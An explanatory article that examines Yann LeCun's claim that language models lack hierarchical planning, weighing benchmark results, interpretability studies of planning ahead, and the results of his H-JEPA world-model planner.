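# Yann LeCun's claim that current AI lacks hierarchical planning

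## What hierarchical planning is and what LeCun claims about it

Hierarchical planning means making a plan in a few coarse steps and then working out each step in finer detail, through as many levels as necessary. Someone planning a holiday chooses the country first, then the train, and much later works out details such as where the passport is. In artificial intelligence (AI), a hierarchical planner is a program that searches for a good coarse plan, then makes each step of that plan the goal of a finer search.

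Hierarchical planning is part of the public argument about AI progress largely because of Yann LeCun, who says that today's leading systems cannot do it and that making them bigger will not help. LeCun is a professor at New York University (NYU) and shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. He was Meta's chief AI scientist from 2018 to 2025, according to Brown University's *Lemley Family Leadership Lecture* (2026). He has a large stake in being right because he left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which is building the alternative he recommends and raised a reported $1 billion in its seed round, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

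### The terms

The dispute is about autoregressive language models (LLMs for short), which read and write text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. An LLM takes all the tokens so far, computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure doesn't require the model to determine how an answer will end before it writes the first word, though the network may work some of that out internally anyway.

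LeCun uses "planning" to mean choosing a sequence of actions by predicting where it leads and comparing the result with a goal. The predictions come from a world model, which LeCun defined in a lecture reported by Brown University (2026) as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. The rules for updating a chessboard after a move are a perfect world model of chess, so a world model need not look like a simulation.

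Planning in a street or kitchen is harder than planning in chess, because no model can predict every detail of what a camera will see next. So the network first encodes what it observes as a list of numbers, called a latent representation, which can leave out detail. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, which gives the pressure of a gas from its temperature, volume and quantity. The law works without the position and speed of each molecule, which nobody could measure.

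LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), the position paper behind most of his later talks, puts these pieces together in a loop:

1. An encoder turns the observation x into a starting state, s[0] = Enc(x).
2. The planner proposes a sequence of actions a[0], a[1], and so on.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow, one at a time: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
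4. A cost function C scores each predicted state, with a low score for states that suit the goal, and the planner adds up the scores.
5. The planner changes the actions to lower the total, and goes back to step 3 until it stops finding improvements.
6. The machine carries out the first action or the first few, observes the world again and starts over.

Control engineers call this model-predictive control, and LeCun does not present it as new. In his version, the machine learns its world model from data, whereas engineers traditionally write the model as equations.

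A flat planner runs the loop only over fine-grained steps, while a hierarchical planner runs it at several levels. The states predicted at one level serve as subgoals, which are intermediate states that the level below tries to reach.

### From an office at NYU to Paris

LeCun's usual example is a trip to Paris, which he described at length in a March 2024 conversation published by the Lex Fridman Podcast as *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He is sitting in his office at NYU and wants to minimise his distance to Paris. At the coarsest level, the plan has two steps: go to the airport and catch a plane. Going to the airport then becomes a goal with its own distance to minimise, and it breaks down into getting to the street and hailing a taxi. Getting to the street means taking the elevator, which requires him to stand up, open the office door, walk to the elevator and push the button. Standing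 up breaks down further, until the plan consists of muscle commands a millisecond apart.

Different facts matter at each level, so the choice of airline doesn't depend on whether the office door is closed. LeCun's *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides for a Harvard lecture that same month, shows two of the levels and lists open questions for each. On the upper level, the traveller has to consider which airline to fly, whether to leave from Newark or JFK, and whether to take a taxi or a train. On the lower level, the questions are whether anything blocks the way, whether to hail a cab or call one, and how bad the traffic is. The slide also labels the same moment "At NYU" on the upper level and "Sitting in my NYU office" on the lower one. Below these two levels, the positions of the chair and the door handle matter, and at the bottom, the body's balance from one instant to the next.

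LeCun gives two reasons why a planner can't skip the levels and work out the muscle commands directly. The first is that it would take too much computation. A ten-hour journey contains 36 million milliseconds, and with only two options at each of them, the number of possible plans would have more than ten million digits. The second is that some of the information doesn't exist yet, which would be a problem even for a computer of unlimited speed. Nobody in the office knows how long the taxi will take to appear or who will be standing in the elevator. A traveller with a coarse plan can set off anyway and fill in the details on the way.

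The coarse plan can reach so far ahead because it leaves so much out. LeCun illustrates this in the 2022 paper with a driver, who can predict the car's exact path for the next few seconds but not for the next half hour, since that depends on traffic lights, pedestrians and other cars. The driver can still predict roughly when the car will arrive. (The Paris trip is not in that paper, which uses a commute to work to make the same point.)

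### How much the levels save

Suppose a task takes twelve steps, with three choices at each. A flat planner that checks every possible plan must check 3¹² = 531,441 of them. If the task instead splits into three stages of four steps, and the upper level has three options for each stage, there are 3³ = 27 coarse plans. After the upper level picks the best one, the lower level plans each stage separately, checking 3⁴ = 81 possible plans per stage. The total is 27 + 3 × 81 = 270 plans, almost two thousand times fewer.

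The saving grows with the length of the task, because the counts for separate stages are added together, while each extra step in a flat plan multiplies the count. At twenty-four steps, a flat planner faces about 282 billion plans, while a hierarchical planner with six coarse steps and six stages of four fine steps faces 729 + 486 = 1,215.

These figures hold only if good subgoals exist and the lower level can reach them. Often it can't. If a strike stops the train to the airport, for example, the planner has to return to the higher level and choose another coarse plan. If only the last of the 27 coarse plans works, and the planner searches all three stages of every one, the count rises to 27 + 27 × 243 = 6,588, which is still only about one-eightieth of the flat figure. The hierarchical search can also miss a better plan that an exhaustive flat search would find, because it covers only plans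 that pass through the chosen subgoals.

The count also assumes the subgoals are already known, and finding them is arguably most of the problem. The design in LeCun's 2022 paper includes a control module, the configurator, that should break a complex task into subgoals. He does not know how it could learn to do this and leaves the question "open for future investigation."

Real planners rarely check every plan. Many of the systems LeCun favours gradually adjust a whole sequence of actions to lower the cost. Zhang, Terver and colleagues explain in *H-JEPA* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, why long tasks are hard for these systems too. A flat planner feeds each prediction back into the world model to get the next one, so small errors compound over many steps. The space of possible action sequences also grows with each step. A level that predicts further ahead at each step covers the same period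 with fewer predictions.

### What LeCun has claimed, and when

The 2022 paper presents hierarchical planning as an open problem for AI as a whole. LeCun lists three main challenges for the field, and the third is how machines can learn to represent what they perceive and what they plan at several levels of abstraction and several time scales. In section 7.1, which reviews earlier work on world models and control and does not mention LLMs, LeCun writes that "Hierarchical planning is a largely unsolved problem."

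LeCun calls hierarchical planning "largely unsolved," but the paper acknowledges that a few hierarchical planners existed. It says that most of them need someone to define the intermediate actions in advance. For example, a programmer can write "go to the airport" into a planner by hand. LeCun's claim is that no machine yet learns for itself which intermediate steps are worth having.

Researchers had been working on that for thirty years. In feudal reinforcement learning, which Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 1992, manager modules set tasks for sub-managers and reward them for completing those tasks. LeCun's paper does not cite it, though the ideas are clearly similar. The paper does cite a 2014 design by Greg Wayne and Larry Abbott, in which a stack of trained predictive models sets intermediate goals for the layers below. It also cites Director, a 2022 system by Danijar Hafner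 and colleagues that uses trial, error and reward to learn a hierarchical world model and how to plan with it. Zhang and colleagues think this line of work is incomplete because hierarchical systems that learn from reward acquire task-specific skills, and hierarchical models that predict video do not control anything.

LeCun makes the other claim, about LLMs, in section 8.3.1 of the paper, under the heading "Scaling is not enough". He gives two reasons. Tokens suit text but not continuous signals such as video, and LLMs are capable of only very limited reasoning because they have no abstract variables over which to search for the best course of action. The second reason concerns planning of any kind, and LeCun doesn't mention levels when he gives it.

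In his talks, LeCun merges the two claims. His Harvard slides list "Memory, Reasoning, Hierarchical Planning" among the things AI is missing, and a slide a little later is titled "Limitations of LLMs: no planning!" On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said of hierarchical planning that "nobody really knows how to do this in AI". In July 2025, according to the session summary in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he named planning as one of four abilities that LLMs lack. At Davos in January 2026, according to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), he called hierarchical planning a "completely unsolved problem in AI". In the slides for his April 2026 Brown lecture, *World Models* (2026), he promised AMI Labs systems that "can plan complex action sequences hierarchically", which he thinks LLMs cannot do. He also gave the company's long-term aim as becoming the main provider of intelligent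 systems.

LeCun's "largely" became "completely" over the same years in which he went from running research at Meta to selling a solution. It would be unfair to read much into the change, since people speak more loosely on stage than in print. The 2022 wording is more careful and easier to defend. The stronger wording was also soon outdated, because nine months after Davos, LeCun and his colleagues published H-JEPA, a trained system that plans at several levels in simulated mazes.

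Merging the claims hides a gap in the argument. If nobody in AI has worked out how to learn hierarchical planning, the whole field shares the problem, and this gives no particular reason to think LLMs are less likely to solve it than other approaches. LeCun needs his separate case against LLMs to support that conclusion.

LeCun's argument also depends on people and animals planning in the way he describes, since they are his proof that it can be done. The Brown slides present it as common knowledge that "any house cat can plan highly complex actions." The 2022 paper cites an experimental study by Mark Ho and colleagues as evidence that people plan with simplified representations of the world that omit irrelevant detail. Zhang and colleagues point to findings that areas of the brain's cortex form a hierarchy of time scales, with slower-changing representations higher up. Both lines of evidence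 fit the theory, but neither shows a brain passing subgoals down from one level to the next. Everyday experience, such as planning a trip to catch a plane, provides some evidence that people do plan this way.

Fridman asked LeCun how much of the Paris trip an LLM could plan, suggesting that one could ask it for ten steps, then for ten steps within each of those, and so on. LeCun agreed that this would work to a point, "where things can be formulated in terms of words", provided the model had trained on similar plans. He added that people also learn most of their high-level plans from others, and that someone who had never heard of airplanes would probably not come up with the trip either. But he denied that an LLM could extend a plan from words to muscle movements, or plan for a situation unlike any in its training data.

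## LeCun's case that language models cannot plan this way

LeCun gives four reasons why LLMs cannot plan as people do. He argues that they don't search over abstract states, their errors multiply as they write, and they spend the same amount of computation on every token. They also learn from text, which he says leaves out most of the knowledge needed to control a body. He could also cite test results, which strongly supported his claim in 2024.

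### The planning tests

LeCun cited a study by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues on the planning slide of his Harvard lecture. Their test, PlanBench, uses puzzles such as Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves one block at a time until the blocks form the required stacks. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) recounts that LLMs at the time of the study rarely produced a valid plan, and did much worse when the researchers disguised the names. Changing the names shouldn't affect a planner that works from the rules, so the models seemed to be relying on familiar words.

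Those Blocksworld puzzles had at most five blocks. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder ones, with up to 477 blocks. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains taken from a 2023 planning competition. They gave the LLMs the rules in a formal notation, allowed no tools and checked every plan with a validation program. In a second round, they replaced every name with a random string. For comparison, they gave the competition's winning planners, which are conventional search programs, 30 minutes per task.

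| System | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

LeCun's claim was fair for the LLMs of early 2024, but it is no longer true of the best ones. Memorisation might explain part of the change, because Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure even with random names. But in the four it never recognised, it solved 141 tasks with normal names and 134 with random ones, so memorisation can't explain much. Conventional planners still need only one processor core, while the LLMs need a cluster, and they are still well ahead at finding the shortest plan.

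Other tests show how uneven the ability is. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi renamed the terms in Blocksworld problems that a simple exhaustive search can solve, and the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. On *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of planning with a very large set of software tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77%, while most other models scored below 60%.

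None of these tests requires a plan at several levels, but the models sometimes make one anyway. In Blocksworld, Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often moves every block to the table first and then builds the stacks from scratch. This is a coarse two-step plan, which the model fills in with single moves. LeCun would presumably call it a template from the training data, with some justification, since the strategy is well known. But he also says that people get most of their high-level plans the same way.

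### Search over abstract states

In the 2022 paper, LeCun argues that an LLM lacks the abstract latent variables his planning loop needs to search over. These are internal quantities that a system can set to different values to compare several interpretations of a situation or courses of action. He adds that giving an LLM a goal dynamically is "essentially impossible".

LeCun's remark about goals is hard to defend. People give LLMs a new goal with every prompt, and each of the 360 planning tasks had its own goal. He may mean that an LLM has no separate cost function that a user could replace. That is true, but it matters only if a goal can't be represented any other way.

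LeCun's argument about search is better. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he proposed an alternative to LLMs in which a network scores how well an answer suits a question, a search finds the abstract thought with the best score, and a simple decoder puts that thought into words. An LLM does nothing like this when it picks the next token. But models trained to reason at length do something similar in the text they generate. They try an approach, detect that it fails and try another.

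In his conversation with Manyika, published in 2026, LeCun said, "There's no search in a pure LLM", but he accepts that some systems do search. Some systems use an LLM to generate many candidates and a second network to pick the best. LeCun and Manyika describe these as "no longer pure LLMs", which is a reasonable engineering distinction because the second network selects the output.

The premise has little bearing on what AI can do if "pure" excludes every model with a checker or with training in reasoning, because that rules out most of the systems people use for difficult work. If "pure" covers any single network that writes one token after another, the premise is false, because it then applies to DeepSeek-R1, which needs no second network to rate its candidates. DeepSeek-R1 solved 157 of the 360 planning tasks, and 93 when the names were random.

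The remaining argument is about efficiency. Searching in words is slow, and Corrêa and colleagues saw Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reach its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a single puzzle. A search over compact abstract states might take far less computation.

### Planning ahead inside the network

LeCun also told Fridman that an LLM will "spit out one token after the other without planning the answer". Researchers can check this by looking inside the network. Rhyming couplets make a good test because a poet who wants the second line to make sense has to think of the rhyme before reaching the end of the line.

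Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from their employer, Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found internal activity representing "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the middle of the line as well as the end. When they inserted "green", the model ended the line with that word instead of a rhyme.

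Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that this evidence comes from a few examples in one closed model. They ran a simpler version of the experiment on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they took the average difference in internal activity between lines ending in one sound and lines ending in the other. They added that difference at a single position, either the last word of the first line or the line break. Most models switched to the new rhyme about as reliably as they normally rhymed. One model that would have written "Soaring above where true joy will sing" wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with a billion parameters.

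Two stricter studies make that doubtful. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced a model's internal state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it did almost nothing, even though the rhyme could be read from that state. Those models kept using the last word of the first line as they wrote, which is closer to memory than to planning.

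In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count something as planning only if the model represents a later word and this representation shapes the words leading up to it. They tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must already represent "accountant" to write "an" rather than "a". The largest model got "an" right more than 80% of the time, while the smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the features for "accountant" made the larger models worse at choosing "an". On couplets, however, steering changed the rhyme without making the rest of the line fit it better, and Hanna and Ameisen found that the models rarely planned several tokens ahead.

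Both studies used models much smaller than the leading ones and found that signs of planning increase with model size. *Natural Language Autoencoders*, an Anthropic paper on translating a model's internal activity into text, reports that the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 also selects "rabbit" ahead of time.

There is also some evidence of internal states. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports that LLMs trained on valid plans learn to encode whether an action is allowed and whether certain facts about the state are true.

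LeCun is therefore wrong that LLMs never plan what they are about to write. But choosing "rabbit" before starting the line is much simpler than comparing several ten-step plans, and none of these experiments shows a network setting subgoals at several levels.

### Errors that compound

LeCun's best-known argument is a formula. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

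P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004%. LeCun calls this "not fixable (without a major redesign)" in his Harvard slides. If the argument were right, any LLM that ever makes a mistake would almost never get a long plan right.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun called "a very strong assumption" on the podcast. It also assumes that errors are never fixed. If a model immediately fixes 99% of its errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.0001, and success at 1,000 tokens rises to about 90%. This only delays the decline, since success falls to 37% at 10,000 tokens.

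The decline stops if the model can also notice and correct an error later. Say that it goes off course with probability e at each token and, once off course, gets back on with probability r. Over a long text, it is on course a fraction r/(r + e) of the time. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, that is 91%, and the length no longer matters. Some errors can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

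The evidence on whether real models recover from errors is mixed. The longest valid plan that Corrêa and colleagues report, produced by GPT-5, has 1,729 steps. Under LeCun's formula, a model would need to make fewer than about one error per 2,500 steps to have an even chance of finishing a plan that long. This was only one plan, in a repetitive elevator puzzle, but it shows how low error rates can go.

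In *GAVEL* (2026), two small Qwen3 models wrote complete plans for long tasks and, without feedback, succeeded 21.8% and 41.2% of the time. When a part of the system outside the model detected invalid plans and sent them back for another try, success rose to 55.4% and 76.4%.

Some evidence also supports LeCun's side. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how LLM agents fail, describes a "no-recovery bottleneck", in which an agent that makes a wrong assumption deep into a task often can't detect it and go back. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) reports that every model tested does worse when it has to write a whole plan at once than when it chooses one step at a time with feedback.

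*Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) proposes a remedy close to LeCun's own, which is to give LLMs an explicit planning level above the detailed reasoning. The researchers made tasks longer by putting up to ten problems into one prompt. Ordinary reasoning models tended to get lost or repeat themselves, while accuracy fell more slowly in the models with a planning level. This supports LeCun's view that levels help with long tasks, but the models that benefited were LLMs.

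The formula is a fair warning about long tasks in which nothing checks the work, but it doesn't prove that LLMs must fail. The warning applies equally to the learned world models LeCun prefers, whose predictions also drift when each one is based on earlier ones.

### A fixed amount of computation per token

An LLM passes every token through the same number of layers, so it does much the same amount of work whether the question is easy, hard or impossible, whereas people think for longer about harder problems. LeCun told Fridman that this shows an LLM's reasoning is primitive, and Kambhampati has made a similar argument.

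The premise is true of a single token. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that this limits transformers, the type of network behind nearly all LLMs. A transformer that has to answer immediately can solve only a limited class of problems, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, however long the input. If standard conjectures hold, that class excludes many tasks whose steps depend on one another.

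But by LeCun's own description, total computation is proportional to the number of tokens, so a model can do more computation by writing more tokens. Each token can also record an intermediate result for the next. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that a somewhat idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, if the number of written steps can grow polynomially with the length of the input.

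The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The proof also does not make every planning problem tractable. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that planning problems of this general kind are PSPACE-complete, so probably no method, including LeCun's, can solve all of them quickly.

Reasoning models do work longer on harder problems, which LeCun said LLMs could not do. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote many more reasoning tokens when the names were random. LeCun was speaking in March 2024, six months before OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length. He did expect systems that plan their answers within a few years, but he thought their design would be extremely different from an autoregressive LLM. Most of the systems that have since appeared are autoregressive LLMs with more training, so this premise no longer supports his conclusion.

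### What text leaves out

The last premise has held up best. In the 2022 paper, LeCun argues that much of human common sense does not appear in any text, because it comes from dealing with the physical world. People don't write down what everyone already knows. For example, a plan to get to the airport eventually depends on knowing how to stand up from a chair, which people don't learn by reading.

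LeCun often supports this by comparing an LLM's training data with what a child sees, but his numbers have changed a lot. In the 2024 slides, a four-year-old has taken in 50 times more data than an LLM. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report from November, gives his latest version, in which both take in about 100 terabytes. Training sets have grown, and LeCun now puts the flow through the optic nerve at 2 megabytes per second, a tenth of his earlier figure. By his own numbers, the amount of data no longer separates the child from the LLM, so his argument has to rest on the kind of data.

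Fridman replied that text implicitly contains a lot of physics. If someone knocks over a cup, people make jokes about it, and from enough jokes a model could learn that cups fall and break. LeCun thought that most of what babies learn is not in text.

Even if LeCun is right, the premise concerns only the lower levels of a plan. Early in the conversation, he said that LLMs "certainly can't plan". Later, Fridman suggested that an LLM might handle the upper levels, such as booking the plane ticket, while a system like JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture, LeCun's design for a world model) dealt with physical reality. LeCun answered "Sure" and insisted only that something else would have to connect the plan to low-level actions, which is a much smaller claim than the one on his slides.

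He has since moved further in this direction. In Seoul in October 2026, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), which relays a Korea Herald report, he said that LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. His complaint was about the physical world, where a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice but no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere.

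Tests with images give him some support. *Plan-Bench* (2026) tested 28 models that take both images and text on 699 questions about space, time and multi-step plans in physical scenes, and the best got 75.0% right. Scores generally rose with model size, and reasoning before answering helped most with multi-step plans, so these models may be at an earlier stage. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) reports worse results. On its multiple-choice questions about physical plans, Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, scored 33.5%, while RoboBrain-2.5, a specialised model with 8 billion, scored 38.3%. Neither score is good, but Kimi's size evidently didn't make up for whatever it lacked.

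Companies already train LLMs on images and video as well as text, which might supply the missing data, but LeCun said in the conversation with Manyika that cutting video into tokens "doesn't work that well". An LLM can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can compute a useful probability for every possible video frame, so he prefers to predict latent representations.

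## LeCun's proposed remedy, H-JEPA, and how it has done in tests

In LeCun's JEPA design, a network predicts latent representations and learns during training to leave out details it can't predict. He proposed in 2022 that a stack of JEPAs could plan at several levels, and in October 2026 he and his colleagues published a trained version. Adding levels greatly improved planning on three of four simulated tasks. But the tasks are tiny compared with planning a trip to Paris, and the researchers still set the time scale of each level by hand.

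### How a JEPA works

A JEPA has two encoders and a predictor. One encoder turns the present observation, x, into a latent representation, and the other does the same for a later observation, y. The predictor guesses the second representation from the first, and training reduces the distance D between the guess and the real thing:

error = D(Enc(y), Pred(Enc(x), z))

The variable z represents what can't be predicted from the present. LeCun gives the example of a video in which a car approaches a fork in the road. The representations can hold the car's position and speed and omit the trees beside the road, while z represents whether the car goes left or right. When a machine uses a JEPA for planning, the predictor also takes an action as input.

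The easiest way to reduce the error is for both encoders to discard all information and give the same output for every input. Every prediction is then perfect, but the model is useless. Researchers call this collapse, and they prevent it by adding a term to the training objective that penalizes constant outputs and rewards informative representations. LeCun's preferred method in 2022, VICReg, requires each number in the representation to vary between examples and discourages duplication between numbers. The 2026 H-JEPA system uses a newer method, SIGReg, which pushes the representations towards a bell-shaped distribution in every direction.

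Zhang and colleagues found a subtler form of collapse when they trained on videos of real robots. The room and lighting differ between recordings but stay the same within each one, so an encoder can represent the room and leave out the robot arm. Its output then varies across recordings, which satisfies SIGReg, and is easy to predict within each recording because the room doesn't change. They proved that no method based only on the overall distribution of representations can rule this out. They instead trained the network to infer, from two successive representations, which action led from one to the other. This works, but it requires recordings that include the robot's actions.

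### The stack and its missing parts

In the 2022 H-JEPA proposal, a second JEPA takes the first one's representations as input and predicts further ahead. Fine detail is harder to predict over a longer period, so training should push the second level to drop more of it. LeCun's high-level "actions" are conditions for the level below to satisfy. "Drive to the station", for example, means "reach a state in which you are at the station".

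LeCun acknowledged that the design left much open, starting with whether anyone could build such a stack and train it from videos. He also had no settled way to handle uncertainty. If z can take k values at each step, there are kᵗ possible futures after t steps, so two values per step give about a million futures after twenty steps. He suggested sampling some of them and pruning the rest.

The biggest gap in the proposal is that LeCun says little about how its two sources of subgoals, the upper level's search and the configurator, work together. He calls the configurator "the most mysterious" part of the proposal and leaves open how it learns.

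The 2026 system gets its subgoals from the search and has no configurator. It also has no latent variable z, so it makes a single prediction for each sequence of actions.

### How the 2026 system plans

The system has up to four levels, which train together. Each has its own encoder and predictor, and each upper level also learns to compress the actions of the level below into a macro-action, a list of four numbers in the simulated tests. With two levels, planning works like this:

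1. The encoders turn the current image and an image of the goal into representations at both levels.
2. The upper level searches for the macro-actions a₂[0], …, a₂[H−1] that bring its last predicted state, s₂[H], as close as possible to the goal, g₂. It minimises the squared distance ‖s₂[H] − g₂‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers.
3. The first state on the best path, s₂[1], becomes the subgoal for the lower level.
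4. The lower level searches for two actions that lead there. Its own predictions contain more detail than the subgoal, so the upper encoder converts them before the comparison. The quantity to minimise is ‖Enc₂(s₁[2]) − s₂[1]‖².
5. The machine carries out those actions, observes the result and plans again from the top.

With three or four levels, steps 3 and 4 repeat on the way down. Only the bottom level outputs real actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints. At every level, the search starts from many random candidates and gradually adjusts them to reduce the distance.

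### Results in simulation

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on four tasks. In the ant maze, a four-legged robot walks to a given place. In the four rooms, a dot has to get through doorways while another dot wanders about. In Cube, a robot arm picks up a cube, and in Push-T, the planner pushes a T-shaped block into position. These are the average success rates over 50 versions of each task and three training runs:

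| Task | Flat planner | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze | 18% | 39% | 73% | 63% |
| Four rooms | 41% | 81% | 96% | 80% |
| Cube | 32% | 47% | 60% | 55% |
| Push-T | 40% | 45% | 17% | 1% |

On the first three tasks, the planners with up to three levels also needed less computation for a given success rate. The fourth level never helped, though on the ant maze and Cube the drop from three levels to four is small enough to be noise. The Cube task is so short that the planner skips the third and fourth levels, so any benefit from those levels on that task must come through training.

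The gains have two sources, one of which is that subgoals split a long search into short ones. To isolate this effect, Zhang and colleagues built a version whose levels all share one latent space, so the upper levels look further ahead without dropping any detail. This version still did better on average than the flat planner on all four tasks.

The other source is a better measure of distance. In the ant maze, the bottom level's representation includes the position of every leg. The distance to the goal in this representation is about the same almost everywhere in the maze, so the planner can't use it to choose a direction. The upper levels keep the ant's location but lose most of the detail about its legs, and distance in their representations falls steadily along the corridors towards the goal. A flat search that measured distance in the upper level of a two-level model succeeded 31% of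 the time, compared with 18% for the ordinary flat planner.

Neither source alone explains the best result. In the three-level model, the full system reached 73%, a flat search with a more abstract distance reached only 22%, and the version with a shared latent space reached a little over half the full system's score.

The second source is closest to LeCun's idea of abstraction, but it appeared in only some tests. An ant's legs move many times faster than its location changes, so the upper levels can drop the leg movements. In Push-T, Cube and the robot videos, the fastest-changing features varied only 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast as the slowest, and the second level kept nearly everything. Measuring distance at the upper levels gave no clear benefit in Push-T or Cube.

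Zhang and colleagues think the three-level planner failed on Push-T because the recordings were too short. Each training clip must contain four top-level states, so it must span at least 61 simulator steps with three levels and 121 with four. Push-T recordings average 125 steps, so the three-level model had 58% as many training clips as the flat one, and the four-level model had 14%.

The kind of training data also matters. In a separate ant-maze experiment, adding a second level did not help when both levels learned from an ant wandering at random. The best two-level planner succeeded 67% of the time. Its lower level was trained on random wandering, and its upper level on an expert that followed shortest paths to goals four cells away. Swapping the two datasets cut success to 2%. The test journeys were only three cells long, shorter than the expert journeys the upper level had trained on,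 so the result is weaker evidence that the system can make new long plans.

### Tests with real robots

Zhang and colleagues tested the 2026 H-JEPA system on video clips, and it has not yet controlled a physical robot. The 16 clips, each about seven seconds long, show a person remotely operating a robot arm to move an object. For each clip, the system got the first and last frames and planned the whole movement without feedback. The score measured how closely the gripper's planned path followed the real one, with 0% for not moving and 100% for a perfect match. The system scored higher with two levels than with one.

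A good path doesn't guarantee that the robot picks anything up. When the researchers checked the score in the Cube simulator, no attempt below a certain score succeeded, but most attempts above it also failed. They treat a higher score as evidence that one planner is better than another, but not of how much better. They list testing on a physical robot as a next step.

An earlier planner, HWM, has already passed such a test. Zhang, Terver, LeCun and others presented it in April 2026 in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*. Its two levels share one latent space. Given a picture of the finished scene, it controlled a real robot arm that had to pick up an object and move it elsewhere. It succeeded in 70% of 50 trials with a cup and 60% of 50 with a box, while the flat planner failed every time. The flat planner chooses movements to get closer to the final picture at every moment,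 but this task requires some that temporarily lead away from it.

The same work gives direct evidence that errors compound. HWM's lower level was more accurate than its upper level for predictions up to a second ahead. Beyond a second and a half, a single prediction by the upper level was more accurate than a chain of up to 16 predictions by the lower level.

### When levels make planning worse

Adding a level can also make planning worse. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added an upper level to LeWorldModel, the flat model that Zhang and colleagues used as their baseline, without retraining the lower level. On Push-T tasks with the goal 50 steps away, success fell from 52.7% to 38.7%. When they replaced the upper level's subgoals with real future states from the recordings, success rose to 73.3%. Evidently, the lower level could follow good subgoals, but the upper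 level wasn't producing them.

The upper level's search exploited flaws in its own model, finding macro-actions that seemed to end almost exactly at the goal but passed through intermediate states the lower level couldn't reach. Keeping the search close to macro-actions from the training data, and following the resulting subgoals in order without replanning them, raised success to 64.0%. With the goal 75 steps away, the best version reached 32.7%, compared with 18.0% for the flat planner. Caselli and colleagues warn against reading these results as a general limit of hierarchy, since HWM did much better on Push-T with a larger model.

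Zhou, Wu and colleagues, including LeCun, tackle the same problem with a planner called ID-WM in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026). Its upper level is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a state that the machine could reach within a set number of steps. The planner searches over the noise, with a penalty for unusual values, so it should consider only reachable subgoals. The lower level then finds the actions. On mazes and block-pushing tasks that take hundreds to thousands of steps, the researchers report a 135% relative improvement over planning with a single-level world model, or somewhat more than double its score.

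In *WARP-JEPA*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in H-JEPA itself. Across 30 trained H-JEPA models, the search took up to 97.7% of the running time. On Push-T, the search found plans that the model rated much better than those of a network trained partly to imitate the recordings, but it succeeded less often, 42% of the time against 48%. Replacing most of the search with networks that propose plans, from which the world model picks the best, made the longer tasks 9.6 to 18.8 times faster and raised success by up to 33 percentage points. These results are somewhat awkward for LeCun, who puts search at the centre of planning, although in his 2022 paper he also suggests training a network to imitate the results of a search.

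### Can planning fail even with perfect predictions?

In *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that long plans can fail even with a perfect world model. They cite an earlier study of simulated robot-arm tasks in which a planner could rank actions reliably only for nearby targets, even with a perfect simulator. They also prove that, in an idealised world without randomness, a flat planner that looks H steps ahead and judges plans by distance to the goal gets stuck wherever no state within H steps is closer to the goal.

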